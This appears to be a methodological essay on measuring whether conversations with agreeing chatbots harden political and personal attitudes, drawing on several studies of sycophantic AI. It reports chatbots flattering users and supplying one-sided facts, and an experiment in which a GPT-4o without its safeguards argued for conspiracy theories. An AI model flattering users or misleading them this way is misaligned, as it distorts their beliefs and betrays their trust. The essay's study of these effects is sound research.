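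In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of answers were already at the maximum on their scale of support for democratic norms before anyone had talked to an AI. They point out that this ceiling made the scale better at detecting a fall in support than a rise.

One remedy is to add more drastic statements, such as "Cities should ban private cars from the centre", so that firm supporters of the charge can still move up the scale. *Confronting Core Issues* describes a more ambitious approach, in which the language model GPT-3 wrote attitude questions and arguments tailored to each participant. The model could identify attitudes that people placed at the top of strength and certainty scales, so the researchers also developed two measures, attitude defense and extremity, that are less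 limited by the ends of the scale.

### Clarity and correctness

In 2007, the psychologists John Petrocelli, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker divided certainty into two parts. *Clarity* is the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and *correctness* is the sense that it is the right one to have. A researcher could measure clarity by asking Ben how sure he is that his answers reflect what he really thinks about the charge, and correctness by asking how sure he is that supporting the charge is right.

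Petrocelli and colleagues found that people's answers to questions about certainty fell into two related but separate groups with different causes. People who expressed an attitude repeatedly became more certain of what their attitude was (clarity), while people who heard that most others shared their attitude became more certain that it was right (correctness). In their experiments, both kinds of certainty made attitudes more resistant to an opposing message.

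A conversation with an agreeing chatbot provides both experiences. Rehearsing his view should make it clearer to Ben, and hearing that it is a good one should make it seem more correct. Since he would also rehearse it with a neutral chatbot, any effect of agreement itself should appear mainly in how correct the view seems when the agreeing chatbot is compared with the neutral one. If a study asks only "How certain are you of your view?", participants have to decide which kind of certainty the question means, and a rise could come from rehearsal alone.

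Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used a measure closer to correctness. In one experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and those given a sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right than those given a non-sycophantic one. But "I was in the right" is also the person's position in the conflict, so a higher rating could mean that someone had grown surer of the same verdict, or that they had moved from thinking both sides were partly to blame to thinking the other person was. Asking separately how sure people were of their rating would help to distinguish the two.

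Certainty is also hard to compare when the position has moved. If Carla is 60% sure of her view at 70 and 60% sure of it at 85, her certainty may not have stayed the same, because the second view is a bolder claim. Someone who switches sides and ends up very certain is a bigger problem, since their high score is evidence against hardening. Leaving out everyone who switched could make the remaining groups no longer comparable, because the chatbot may have affected who switched. It is better to ask how sure people are that the side they first took is right, so that switching lowers the score. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar for most of the decisions in their study, measuring how certain people were that the correct answer lay in the direction they had been leaning.

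### Asking people whether they changed

A quicker method is to ask people at the end whether the conversation made them more or less supportive of the charge. This measures perceived change, which may differ from the change in their ratings.

Asking people how much their views have changed can give a different result from comparing their ratings before and after. In a well-known 1979 study of polarization, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. When asked to judge how much they had changed, each group reported becoming more convinced of its own side. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues compared such judgements with ratings from before and after the reading. Some participants said their attitudes had become more extreme, but the ratings did not show a corresponding polarization.

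People often can't remember what they thought twenty minutes ago, so they may judge how much they have changed by how the conversation felt. Ben answered 70 both times, but he might have enjoyed getting many good reasons for the charge and conclude that he now supports it more strongly. He could also be right, because the scale may have been too coarse to detect a small shift. Similarly, someone who answered 100 at the start can't give a higher rating later but can still report becoming more supportive. Perceived change is therefore worth recording as a separate outcome, after the final ratings so that it does not influence them.

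### Agreeing chatbots and political attitudes

The most direct evidence on extremity and certainty comes from three experiments with 3,285 people in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how each experiment was set up.

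| Experiment | Participants | Topics | Models | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Agreeing, challenging, unprompted, off-topic control |
| 2 | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 | As in experiment 1 |
| 3 | 1,183 | A political issue, as before | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Agreeing and challenging, each with or without facts, and the control |

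In the first experiment, Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, both before and after a short chat with a chatbot. The researchers told the agreeing chatbot to validate and affirm the participant's perspective, and the challenging one to question it and open the person up to alternatives. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even in each experiment, which reduces the risk of mistaking persuasion in one direction for a general move towards the extremes.

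Conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging chatbots did the reverse. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that agreement raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control. If all these figures use the same control, the agreeing and challenging groups differed in extremity by about 5 points, and agreement accounts for slightly more than half of that difference.

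A rise of 2.68 points on a scale from 0 to 100 is small and would take someone from 80 to just under 83, but it followed a single short conversation. It is also an average, so everyone may have moved slightly, or one person in ten may have moved by 27 points. Random error probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because many people hold views on gun control far from the midpoint, where errors add very little to E.

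The unprompted GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, which the researchers had not expected. Iyer interprets this to mean that GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot. That may be right, but the ratings measure only how people responded, not how the chatbot behaved. The result also doesn't establish that the agreeing chatbot had a larger effect than the unprompted one, because two effects can be close in size even when only one is statistically significant. Establishing that would take a direct comparison between the two arms, which would also help with certainty because the effects of rehearsal should largely cancel out.

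#### Facts and validation

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tried to find out which part of agreement was responsible. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts.

When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a challenging one. When the chatbots gave no facts, Iyer reports no difference in extremity between the two groups. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation.

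This fits Batista and Griffiths's theory that a user grows more confident because the chatbot offers evidence that fits the user's guess. It also suggests that removing compliments would make chatbots less enjoyable without making users' views much less extreme.

Agreeing chatbots could leave people with more extreme views than challenging ones because supportive facts make views more extreme, because opposing facts make them more moderate, or both. Separating these effects requires comparing each group that received facts with the control group. The experiment found no difference between the chatbots that gave no facts, but the effect of a short conversation could have been too small to detect. Validation might have more effect over many conversations, or on beliefs about oneself. The agreeing chatbots did strengthen people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence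 and empathy, about which a chatbot has few facts to offer.

If facts are the main cause, some of the change may also be justified learning, although the chatbot would have given an opponent the opposite facts. Participants seem not to have suspected this selection, since they regarded the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. (They also preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose them more often, which matters for who is exposed to such effects outside an experiment.)

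The results come from a preprint, which according to Hedrih had not gone through peer review by January 2026.

### An experiment that found no increase in certainty

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, apparently by Sevi and Mekik, reports a different result for certainty. In this preregistered experiment, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The researchers told the model to strengthen or weaken some people's stated views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, while others had a non-political conversation. The weakening chats reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, but the strengthening chats had no detectable effect on it.

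This conflicts with the 4-point rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found, because both teams had a chatbot support the participant's own view and then measured how sure the person was. The models and topics differed, which may explain the conflict. For example, someone may already have heard most of the arguments for their side in one debate but not in another. A chatbot that sets out to strengthen a view may also behave differently from one that validates the person who holds it.

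A ceiling effect could produce this pattern, since people who are already very confident have much more room to fall than to rise on the scale. Researchers could check for this by looking at how many participants began near the top and whether the strengthening chats worked on the rest. Without that information, it would be premature to conclude that AI can weaken political attitudes but cannot strengthen them.

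### When "attitude-congruent" means that the AI disagreed

Zhu and colleagues report that "attitude-congruent" dialogues with an AI reduced polarization. "Congruent" here means that participants argued for their own views. The AI argued against those views, so the result need not conflict with what Rathje and colleagues found.

The experiment included 527 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats. Of these, 469 talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. In the first session, the topics were postal voting, federal health policies, trade unions, and drilling for oil and gas. Participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party and had to take the opposite side. The AI opened with a provocative statement of its position, and the two exchanged arguments for a median of about 16 minutes. The AI tried to win some of the conversations and looked for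 common ground in others.

In half of the design, people were asked to argue for what they already believed, and the AI argued against it. In the other half, they were asked to play devil's advocate against their own view, so the AI defended what they really thought. Neither version matches an ordinary chatbot that agrees with its user, but the table shows which arms of the two studies are comparable.

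| Study and arm | What the participant argued | What the AI argued | What happened to positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, agreeing | Their own view | The participant's view | Became more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues, challenging | Their own view | Against the participant's view | Became less extreme |
| Zhu and colleagues, attitude-congruent | Their own view | Against the participant's view | Moved towards the other side |
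| Zhu and colleagues, attitude-incongruent | Against their own view | The participant's real view | Moved less towards the other side |

People in the attitude-congruent dialogues moved further towards the opposing position than people in the attitude-incongruent ones (Cohen's *d* = 0.20). They also moved further than people who wrote an essay supporting their own view (*d* = 0.43), but the essay group was very small. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, that comparison also does not separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of having a dialogue at all. The shift did not extend to the three issues that people had not discussed.

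The two studies do not conflict. In both, people became less attached to their position after an AI argued against it. Zhu and colleagues did not test what happens when an AI agrees with someone, but they did show that defending one's own view at length does not always entrench it, at least when the other party has good replies.

The attitude-incongruent dialogues come closest to giving people one-sided evidence without validation, because people heard an AI make the case for what they already believed. Their positions shifted no more than those of people who wrote the corresponding essay alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an apparently knowledgeable AI back their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. This is plausible, but participants were also arguing for the other side, which could have weakened their views. And 17.3% of people in these conditions failed to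 argue against the AI as instructed, so some may have agreed with a chatbot that agreed with them.

The studies also score changes differently. Zhu and colleagues counted any movement towards the other side as a reduction in polarization, so their score is D with its sign reversed. Someone who went from 70 to 25 would count as 45 points less polarized, although their E would have risen from 20 to 25.

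Their main outcome was *affective* polarization, the gap between how people judge those on their own side and those on the other. The attitude-congruent dialogues reduced this gap more than the attitude-incongruent ones did, but only 15% of that difference was consistent with an effect that worked by changing people's positions. Feelings about opponents can improve even when positions don't change. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that AI conversations that defied people's expectations about the parties reduced both affective polarization and how divided people thought the parties were. Participants' own attitudes on the issues became neither more moderate nor more extreme.

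## Testing resistance to later counterarguments

A person can become more extreme and more certain and still change their mind at the first good objection. Researchers therefore test hardening most directly by letting people talk to a chatbot, giving some of them a counterargument afterwards, and measuring how much their views change.

### The two-by-two design

Researchers randomly assign half the participants to discuss the congestion charge with an agreeing chatbot and half to discuss it with a neutral one. The two chatbots could be a matched pair like the one Ibrahim and colleagues built for personal advice. A random half of each group then reads a counterargument, while the rest read something equally long on another subject. Everyone rates their position at the end.

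The researchers score these ratings so that the side a person started on is always the high end, which turns an opponent's 30 into a 70. If Y is a group's average score, the measure of hardening is:

H = (Y agree, attacked − Y agree, not attacked) − (Y neutral, attacked − Y neutral, not attacked)

Each bracket is the effect of the counterargument after one kind of chat. It is normally negative because the counterargument pulls people away from their own side. H is positive if the counterargument moved people less after the agreeing chat. Three invented results show how to read H.

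| Result | After the agreeing chat | After the neutral chat | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 74 without the attack, 70 with it | 70 without, 60 with | −4 − (−10) = +6 |
| Persuasion only | 74 without, 64 with | 70 without, 60 with | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Softening | 74 without, 60 with | 70 without, 60 with | −14 − (−10) = −4 |

In all three cases, the agreeing chatbot left people 4 points further towards their own side than the other group. In the second case, the counterargument moved both groups back by 10 points, so the 4-point gap remained. A team that gave everyone the counterargument and compared only the final ratings could mistake that gap for resistance.

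Another version shows everyone the counterargument and asks for their position just before and just after it. This needs fewer people, but someone who has just stated a position may feel bound to stand by it, so the extra question could harden the view it is supposed to measure. The four-group design avoids this problem because nobody has to state a position between the chat and the counterargument.

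H could still be positive because the neutral chatbot loosened people's views. Researchers could check for this by adding two groups that don't chat and showing counterarguments to only one of them. H could also be positive because people learned something that justified holding their views more firmly.

### When a smaller movement is not more resistance

H is calculated as if a point meant the same thing everywhere on the scale, which isn't true for beliefs stated as probabilities. Suppose that after the chats, the neutral group is 70% sure that congestion charges reduce traffic and the agreeing group is 90% sure. Both groups then read about a city where traffic did not fall, and both halve their odds in response.

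- At 70%, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Half of that is 1.17, which is a probability of about 54%.
- At 90%, the odds are 90 to 10, or 9. Half of that is 4.5, which is a probability of about 82%.

The neutral group falls by 16 points and the agreeing group by 8, so H is +8, even though both groups give the evidence the same weight. The agreeing chatbot persuaded people, and the result looks like hardening only because views are measured on a percentage scale.

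Researchers can fix this by converting each person's answer to *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), before averaging. Halving the odds subtracts 0.69 from the log-odds, whatever the person's starting answer. Here, the neutral group falls from 0.85 to 0.15 and the agreeing group from 2.20 to 1.50, so H is zero.

Log-odds create a new problem at the ends of the scale. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace them with something like 0.5% and 99.5%, and the values they choose affect the measured change. Someone who drops from 100% to 90% loses 3.1 units if the researchers treat 100% as 99.5%, but 4.7 if they treat it as 99.9%. Small slips of the slider also have larger effects near the ends. Moving it from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, about as much as doubling the odds, whereas moving it from 50 to 51 adds only 0.04.

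An attitude rating has no odds to halve, because a rating of 70 for support of the charge isn't a 70% chance of anything. The top of an attitude scale may be compressed in a similar way, but nobody knows by how much, so log-odds would be just one arbitrary way of stretching it.

Even the first result in the table is open to this doubt. If the step from 70 to 74 represents as large a difference in feeling as the step from 60 to 70, the attack had the same effect on both groups and the +6 disappears. Log-odds stretch the scale less than that, and H would still be positive if everyone were at their group's average. But if both groups averaged 70 without the attack, and the attack lowered the agreeing group to 66 and the neutral group to 60, no stretching of the scale could explain the gap, provided that answers are spread out similarly in the two groups. The test is therefore most convincing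 when agreement has not moved people's positions, and a study of persuasion would miss the effect in that case.

### Choosing the counterargument

The test needs a counterargument that is strong enough to move people but not overwhelming. One that moves nobody can't show who is resisting, and a weak one makes resistance hard to detect. Suppose agreement removes a third of a counterargument's effect. H, the amount removed, is then 1 point if the counterargument normally moves people by 3 points and 4 points if it normally moves them by 12, and detecting the smaller figure takes a far larger sample. If the counterargument is overwhelming, people who would respond differently to an ordinary one may all give in.

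Arguments about policy usually have weak effects. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue in several styles against Americans' positions on immigration and schools. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), apparently describing the same experiments, reports that views moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. Argyle and colleagues compare the language model to a well-trained confederate, an assistant who plays a fixed part in an experiment, because it can vary an argument while keeping its tone and format the same. According to PsyPost, the researchers also analysed the messages and confirmed that the core claims did not change with the style. A study of hardening would need the same check to make sure that people from the agreeing and neutral chats met equally good counterarguments.

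The interpretation of H depends on how long after the chat people see the counterargument. Immediately after a chat, they can still recall the chatbot's points and may still be in a good mood from it. A positive H after a week would be better evidence that the view itself had changed. Researchers using panels that follow the same people can delay the counterargument for longer.

#### Aiming at the belief that matters

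A counterargument can change a person's belief without changing their attitude. Ben might accept that the charge won't reduce traffic but still support it because he cares mainly about clean air.

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), a preprint, tests this explanation for why fact-checks often correct people's beliefs without changing their attitudes. In two online experiments, a language model first drew out an attitude each participant held deeply and a "focal belief" they described as central to it. Participants then received a factual argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo. Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they addressed, and the effects were still present a week later. But the arguments against focal beliefs changed attitudes more, and for longer.

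Tailored attacks like these could make the test of resistance much more sensitive on political topics. But the researchers should ask for the central belief before the first chat. Otherwise, an agreeing chatbot might give Ben a new favourite reason before they ask, and the two groups would face different attacks.

The neutral chatbot may well also raise the best objection to Ben's central belief as part of a balanced discussion, and hearing it again in the attack an hour later will move him less. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot would be hearing it for the first time and would move more. H would then be too low, and could be negative even when agreement had hardened people's views. Researchers can check the transcripts for this overlap, or reserve one good objection that the neutral chatbot is instructed to avoid.

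### An AI dialogue as a strong attack

Researchers already have a method of counterargument that works on firmly held beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to study why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They were not studying hardening, but a test of hardening could use their procedure for its second step, when participants face counterarguments.

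Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their evidence for it. A language model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, and their average rating was about 81. An AI then argued against the theory over several turns, answering the person's reasons, and the person rated the statement again.

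| Experiment | What the AI did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4) | Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | Informed people instead of trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| 1 | Kept its replies to about half the length | 13.8 |
| 1 | Argued in an exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Tried to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| 2 (GPT-5.2) | Standard debunking dialogue | 14.6 |
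| 2 | Sent a single tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

In the second experiment, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by about 13 points more than the unrelated conversation did. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

Removing facts was the only change that clearly weakened the attack. Conversations in that arm contained an average of 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other arms of the first experiment. The remaining variations, including one that warned people of the AI's aim, did not detectably change the attack's effect. They may still have had smaller effects, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points from the standard dialogue, more than half of that dialogue's effect.

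The dialogue also lowered belief among people who might have seemed unlikely to change their minds, including those whose friends and relatives believed the theory. In the second experiment, the reduction relative to the control was 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world and 14.7 points among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Part of this strength must come from the topic. Most conspiracy theories are false, so a well-informed model has plenty of evidence against them. Someone who values clean air above drivers' convenience has not made a factual error, so the same procedure might move them by only a few points, as is usual for politics.

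#### Keeping the attack standard

In a dialogue, the attack depends on what the participant says. If the agreeing chatbot has given Ben ten reasons for the charge, he can put all ten to the second AI, which will use its replies to answer them. A person from the neutral group might mention two reasons and hear different counterarguments. H would then reflect differences in the attack as well as in resistance.

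The single message could avoid this problem. A model could write it from what each person said before the first chat, so the agreeing chatbot would not influence its content. The single message retained an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, although the uncertainty is wide (58% to 101%). Less than 1% of participants left the study with the single message, compared with about 5% who left during or after the full dialogue.

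Using an AI to deliver the attack could also hide hardening. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined their second experiment with two earlier ones, they found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a debunking effect about 2 points larger. A pleasant chat with an agreeing AI might raise that trust and make the next AI more persuasive, offsetting any added resistance. The link with trust is only a correlation, and the debunking also worked on people with little trust. To test this explanation, researchers could give some participants the same facts through a newspaper article or a named human expert. If H were similar whether or not an AI delivered the facts, the explanation would be unlikely.

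### Recording how people resist

People who keep their view after hearing a counterargument may have different reasons. One person may find a flaw in the argument, while another may decide that the source is not worth listening to. Researchers can ask about the first reason directly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasion experiment with 1,500 people, used three questions to measure how much participants argued back in their own minds. The answers were fairly consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

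Researchers can also ask people to list the thoughts they had while reading the counterargument. Coders who don't know which chatbot a person used can then sort these thoughts into objections to the counterargument, reasons for the person's own view, and remarks about the source.

Transcripts can show that participants dismissed the source, which a rating scale would miss. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from a debunking study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Some participants treated the AI as gullible, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues argue that such judgements can weaken an attack on someone's view, however good its arguments are, and that researchers should ask what people believe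 about the AI before the conversation.

If the agreeing chatbot produced a positive H and people raised more objections to the argument, the chatbot may have taught them how to defend their view. If people mostly called the second AI biased, they may have learned only to distrust anyone who disagrees. Neither pattern would prove the mechanism, because people may resist for one reason and report another, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to argue back.

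### Can certainty stand in for resistance?

Asking people how sure they are takes seconds, but the evidence is mixed on whether certainty predicts resistance well enough to replace testing people with a counterargument. Some of the best-known experiments on the subject measured certainty after the counterargument instead of before it.

In 2002, Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty asked people to argue against a message they disagreed with. Some believed its arguments were strong, and others believed they were weak. The two groups' attitudes were similar afterwards, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain of their views. This shows that resisting an attack can raise certainty, but not that people who are certain beforehand will resist.

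Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023) found in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* that the effect depends on how people think they resisted. In their first experiment, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read the same three arguments against the tests. Half thought these were the strongest arguments available, and half the weakest. After the students wrote down their thoughts, a sham computer analysis gave everyone 9 out of 10, either for refuting the message or for supporting their own opinion.

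Students who believed they had refuted the message rated their certainty at 7.0 out of 9 if they thought its arguments were strong and 6.1 if they thought them weak. For students who believed they had supported their own opinion, the perceived strength of the arguments made almost no difference. A second experiment with 287 students found the same pattern. The paper reports an effect as large as in the first experiment (*d* = 0.53), but the averages it gives imply an effect of about 0.34.

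The labels changed how certain people were, but did not detectably change their attitudes in either experiment. Blankenship and colleagues did not challenge the view again, so it is unknown whether the more certain students would have resisted a later counterargument better. A chatbot study should measure the effect of agreement on certainty in the groups that read no counterargument, because in the other groups high certainty may come from the chat or from having resisted the counterargument.

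#### An experiment that found no link

*Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion* (DeAngelis, 2012), a master's thesis from Michigan State University, tested the prediction in the right order. Students spent seven minutes writing about either a proposed rise in tuition fees or volunteering. DeAngelis expected writing about the rise to make students more certain of their view on it. At least a week later, half of each group read a message in favour of the rise. This is the same two-by-two design, with a writing task in place of the agreeing chatbot.

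Students who read the message moved 0.58 points towards the fee rise on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.04 for the others. But the writing task did not raise certainty, so the experiment could not test the effects of certainty. DeAngelis then used the certainty that students had reported at the start, and found no sign that the message moved the more certain students less (*p* = 0.73). With about 140 students in this analysis, she could have missed a modest link.

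She did find that more certain students were less likely to change their answers. The odds of any change roughly halved with each extra point of certainty. This held whether or not students had read the message, so it is evidence of stability rather than resistance. It could also be a floor effect, since most students strongly opposed the rise and the strongest opponents tended to be the most certain.

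DeAngelis also criticises the 2007 experiment by Petrocelli and colleagues, in which people who learned that most students shared their view became more certain and then resisted a message better. Those people had also learned that the message expressed a minority opinion, which may have made it less persuasive regardless of their certainty. An agreeing chatbot could likewise make the user more certain and make the next critic look like an outlier. An experiment on certainty needs to separate these effects, but H includes both because it measures any change in resistance that agreement causes.

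Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker's amplification account is another reason not to rely on certainty. If certainty makes one-sided attitudes more resistant and ambivalent ones less resistant, the same 4-point rise in certainty could accompany a positive H among people who see only benefits in the congestion charge and a negative H among people who are torn, and the average H might be close to zero. Researchers can test for this by asking people, before the first chat, to rate separately how good and how bad they think the charge would be.

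### Support without practice

People can also become confident in a belief because they have never had to defend it. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants received arguments for the belief. Others received a few objections and either practised refuting them or read refutations. Both groups later read a strong attack on the belief.

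In McGuire's experiments, supportive arguments alone protected a belief from later attack much less well than refutations of objections did. Refutations helped even when the attack used different objections. McGuire called this *inoculation*, by analogy with a vaccine, because a weak version of the opposing case prepared people for the full one. He also found that supportive arguments could make a belief look stronger before the attack but still leave it poorly defended.

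An agreeing chatbot that gives Ben only reasons in favour of the charge resembles the supportive treatment. It might make him more certain without making him more resistant to counterarguments, so his ratings would be higher after the chat but H would be zero or less. A neutral chatbot that raises objections and explains how supporters answer them resembles the refutations, so it could make people more resistant without agreeing with them.

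The analogy has limits. McGuire chose beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, whereas most people with a view on congestion charges have met someone who disagrees. Agreeing chatbots may also refute objections, as when one tells Ben that critics worry about night workers but the city could exempt them. Coders should therefore count refutations in the transcripts separately from supportive arguments. A stronger test would compare two versions of the agreeing chatbot, only one of which raises and answers objections.

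Costello, Pennycook and Rand report a result that partly fits McGuire's idea. People who said they had met many arguments against their conspiracy theory were no harder to persuade than others. But the weaker people considered the arguments they had heard, the less their belief changed, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation on that question. Being able to answer opposing arguments may protect a belief better than merely having heard them. Alternatively, people who considered the arguments weak may just have been more stubborn and inclined to call any objection weak.

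### The nearest experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have given people an agreeing or neutral AI chat, then argued against their view, and compared the results with groups that heard no counterargument, so there is no estimate of H for agreeing chatbots. No participant in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* had the strengthening chat followed by the weakening one.

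The closest sequence comes from research on deliberate deception. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against the theory. Belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it.

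The people whom the AI had misled then learned of the deception and had a second AI conversation, which rebutted the false claims from the first. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. In a second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. One participant in that experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99% after the first conversation, and ended at 10%.

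A single conversation could create a belief that a correction undid a few minutes later. In the first experiment, the correction moved people about 7 points further than the debunking conversation moved those who had heard no case for the theory. If the first conversation had hardened people's belief, the correction should have moved them less than the debunking conversation moved the others.

The comparison is too uneven to estimate H, though. The misled group started the second conversation with a stronger belief, which had more room to weaken. The correction also came with an admission that the first AI had lied, which gave people a reason to discard everything it had told them. Real users who leave an agreeing chatbot and meet an opponent get no such admission. The participants had also begun undecided, so the AI was giving them a new belief rather than agreeing with one they already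 held.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot and then received the same rebuttal, and they could hardly have left misled participants uncorrected. A study of congestion charges would have less of this problem, because the agreeing chatbot could make only true claims and participants given no counterargument could read one after their final rating.

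## Measuring hardening through choices and actions

Researchers also observe what people do after a chat, because a rating has no consequences for the person who gives it. Ben can raise his support for the congestion charge from 70 to 80 because he enjoyed the chat. If he has to spend part of his own payment to back the charge, or turn down money to keep the option he prefers, he has a reason to consider how much he cares.

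A single choice can miss hardening, though. Someone may vote for the charge both before and after a chat, even if the chat has made that vote much harder to change.

### What researchers can observe

| Measure | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid decision | Participants divide a bonus, invest money or take on work, and the researchers carry out the decision | Shows what people choose, but not how hard the choice would be to change |
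| Switching price | Participants state the smallest payment for which they would give up the option they prefer | The question is unfamiliar, and some people refuse any price |
| Opposing information | Participants choose what to read, or give up money to read or avoid the other side | People may skip what they already know and read what they want to refute |
| Letter or message | Participants write to someone on the other side, and coders look for apologies or concessions | Words cost little if nobody will ever receive them |

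A researcher could give each participant $10 and let them donate any part of it to a campaign for or against the congestion charge. People might give more to their own side after talking to a chatbot that agrees with them than after a neutral chat. Their views may have become more extreme, or they may just be keener to act on the views they already held, and neither is hardening by itself.

To measure interest in the other side, the researcher could offer Ben one article for the charge and one against it and record which he opens, or offer him 50 cents to read the one that opposes his view and record whether he refuses. A refusal could mean that he has closed his mind, or that the chatbot has already told him what the article says. Reading it doesn't prove he is open-minded either, because he may be looking for mistakes. It helps to ask for his position again afterwards.

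Letters can reveal things that rating scales don't measure, such as whether the writer mentions the other person's reasons. Researchers can also test resistance by having participants read the other person's side of the story and then write a second letter.

### The price of switching

Suppose Dana can take an evening class in either cookery or pottery, and she prefers cookery. Before she talks to a chatbot, someone would have to pay her at least $5 to switch to pottery. She then tells the chatbot that she is leaning towards cookery, and it agrees. Afterwards, someone would have to pay her at least $12. She picks cookery both times, so a record of her choices shows no change, even though the payment needed to make her switch has risen by $7.

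Dana could name a large sum, so researchers need a procedure that rewards honesty. They ask for the lowest price she would accept to switch, and then draw a payment at random, say between $0 and $20. If the draw is at least her price, she gets the pottery class and the amount drawn. Otherwise she gets the cookery class. Her answer affects whether she switches, but not how much she receives if she does. If her true price is $12 and she says $15, a draw of $13 leaves her with cookery when she would rather have had pottery and $13. If she says $9, a draw of $10 gives her pottery and $10, which she likes less than cookery.

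Researchers again need a neutral chat for comparison. If the average price rose from $5 to $9 after a neutral chat and from $5 to $12 after an agreeing one, agreement would account for only $3 of the $7 rise. With enough participants, researchers can skip the first price and compare the two groups only after the chat, which avoids any pressure on participants to be consistent with their first answer.

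A higher price can also be justified. Dana's price would rise if the chatbot correctly told her that the pottery studio has no working kiln. And someone who turns down money to switch may still be persuaded by an argument. Dana might refuse $11 to switch, then change her mind at once when she hears that the cookery teacher has left.

Researchers must also decide what to do with people who change sides. Suppose four people have prices of $1, $5, $5 and $9, which average $5. The chat leaves three of them as they were but persuades the first to prefer pottery, and she would now pay $3 to avoid cookery. Her price becomes −$3, and the average falls to $4. If the researchers leave her out because she no longer prefers cookery, the average rises to $6.33, which looks like hardening even though none of the remaining three changed.

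The method suits classes and job offers better than political opinions. Ben might refuse any sum of money to sign a petition against the congestion charge because he thinks selling his signature is wrong. His refusal would be weak evidence of whether an argument could change his mind.

### When ratings spread apart after a choice

Combining choices with ratings can create the appearance of hardening. In a procedure psychologists have used since the 1950s, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Psychologists long took this change as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. A chatbot study could easily follow the same steps by having people rate two job offers, discuss them with the chatbot, choose one, and rate both again.

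In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings contain random error, so a person may prefer one of two items they rated the same. Their choice then shows which one they already preferred.

Suppose Dana rates both classes at 60, and each rating is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. Her true liking for each class is then either 55 or 65, which gives four equally likely cases.

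| True liking for cookery | True liking for pottery | Her choice | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
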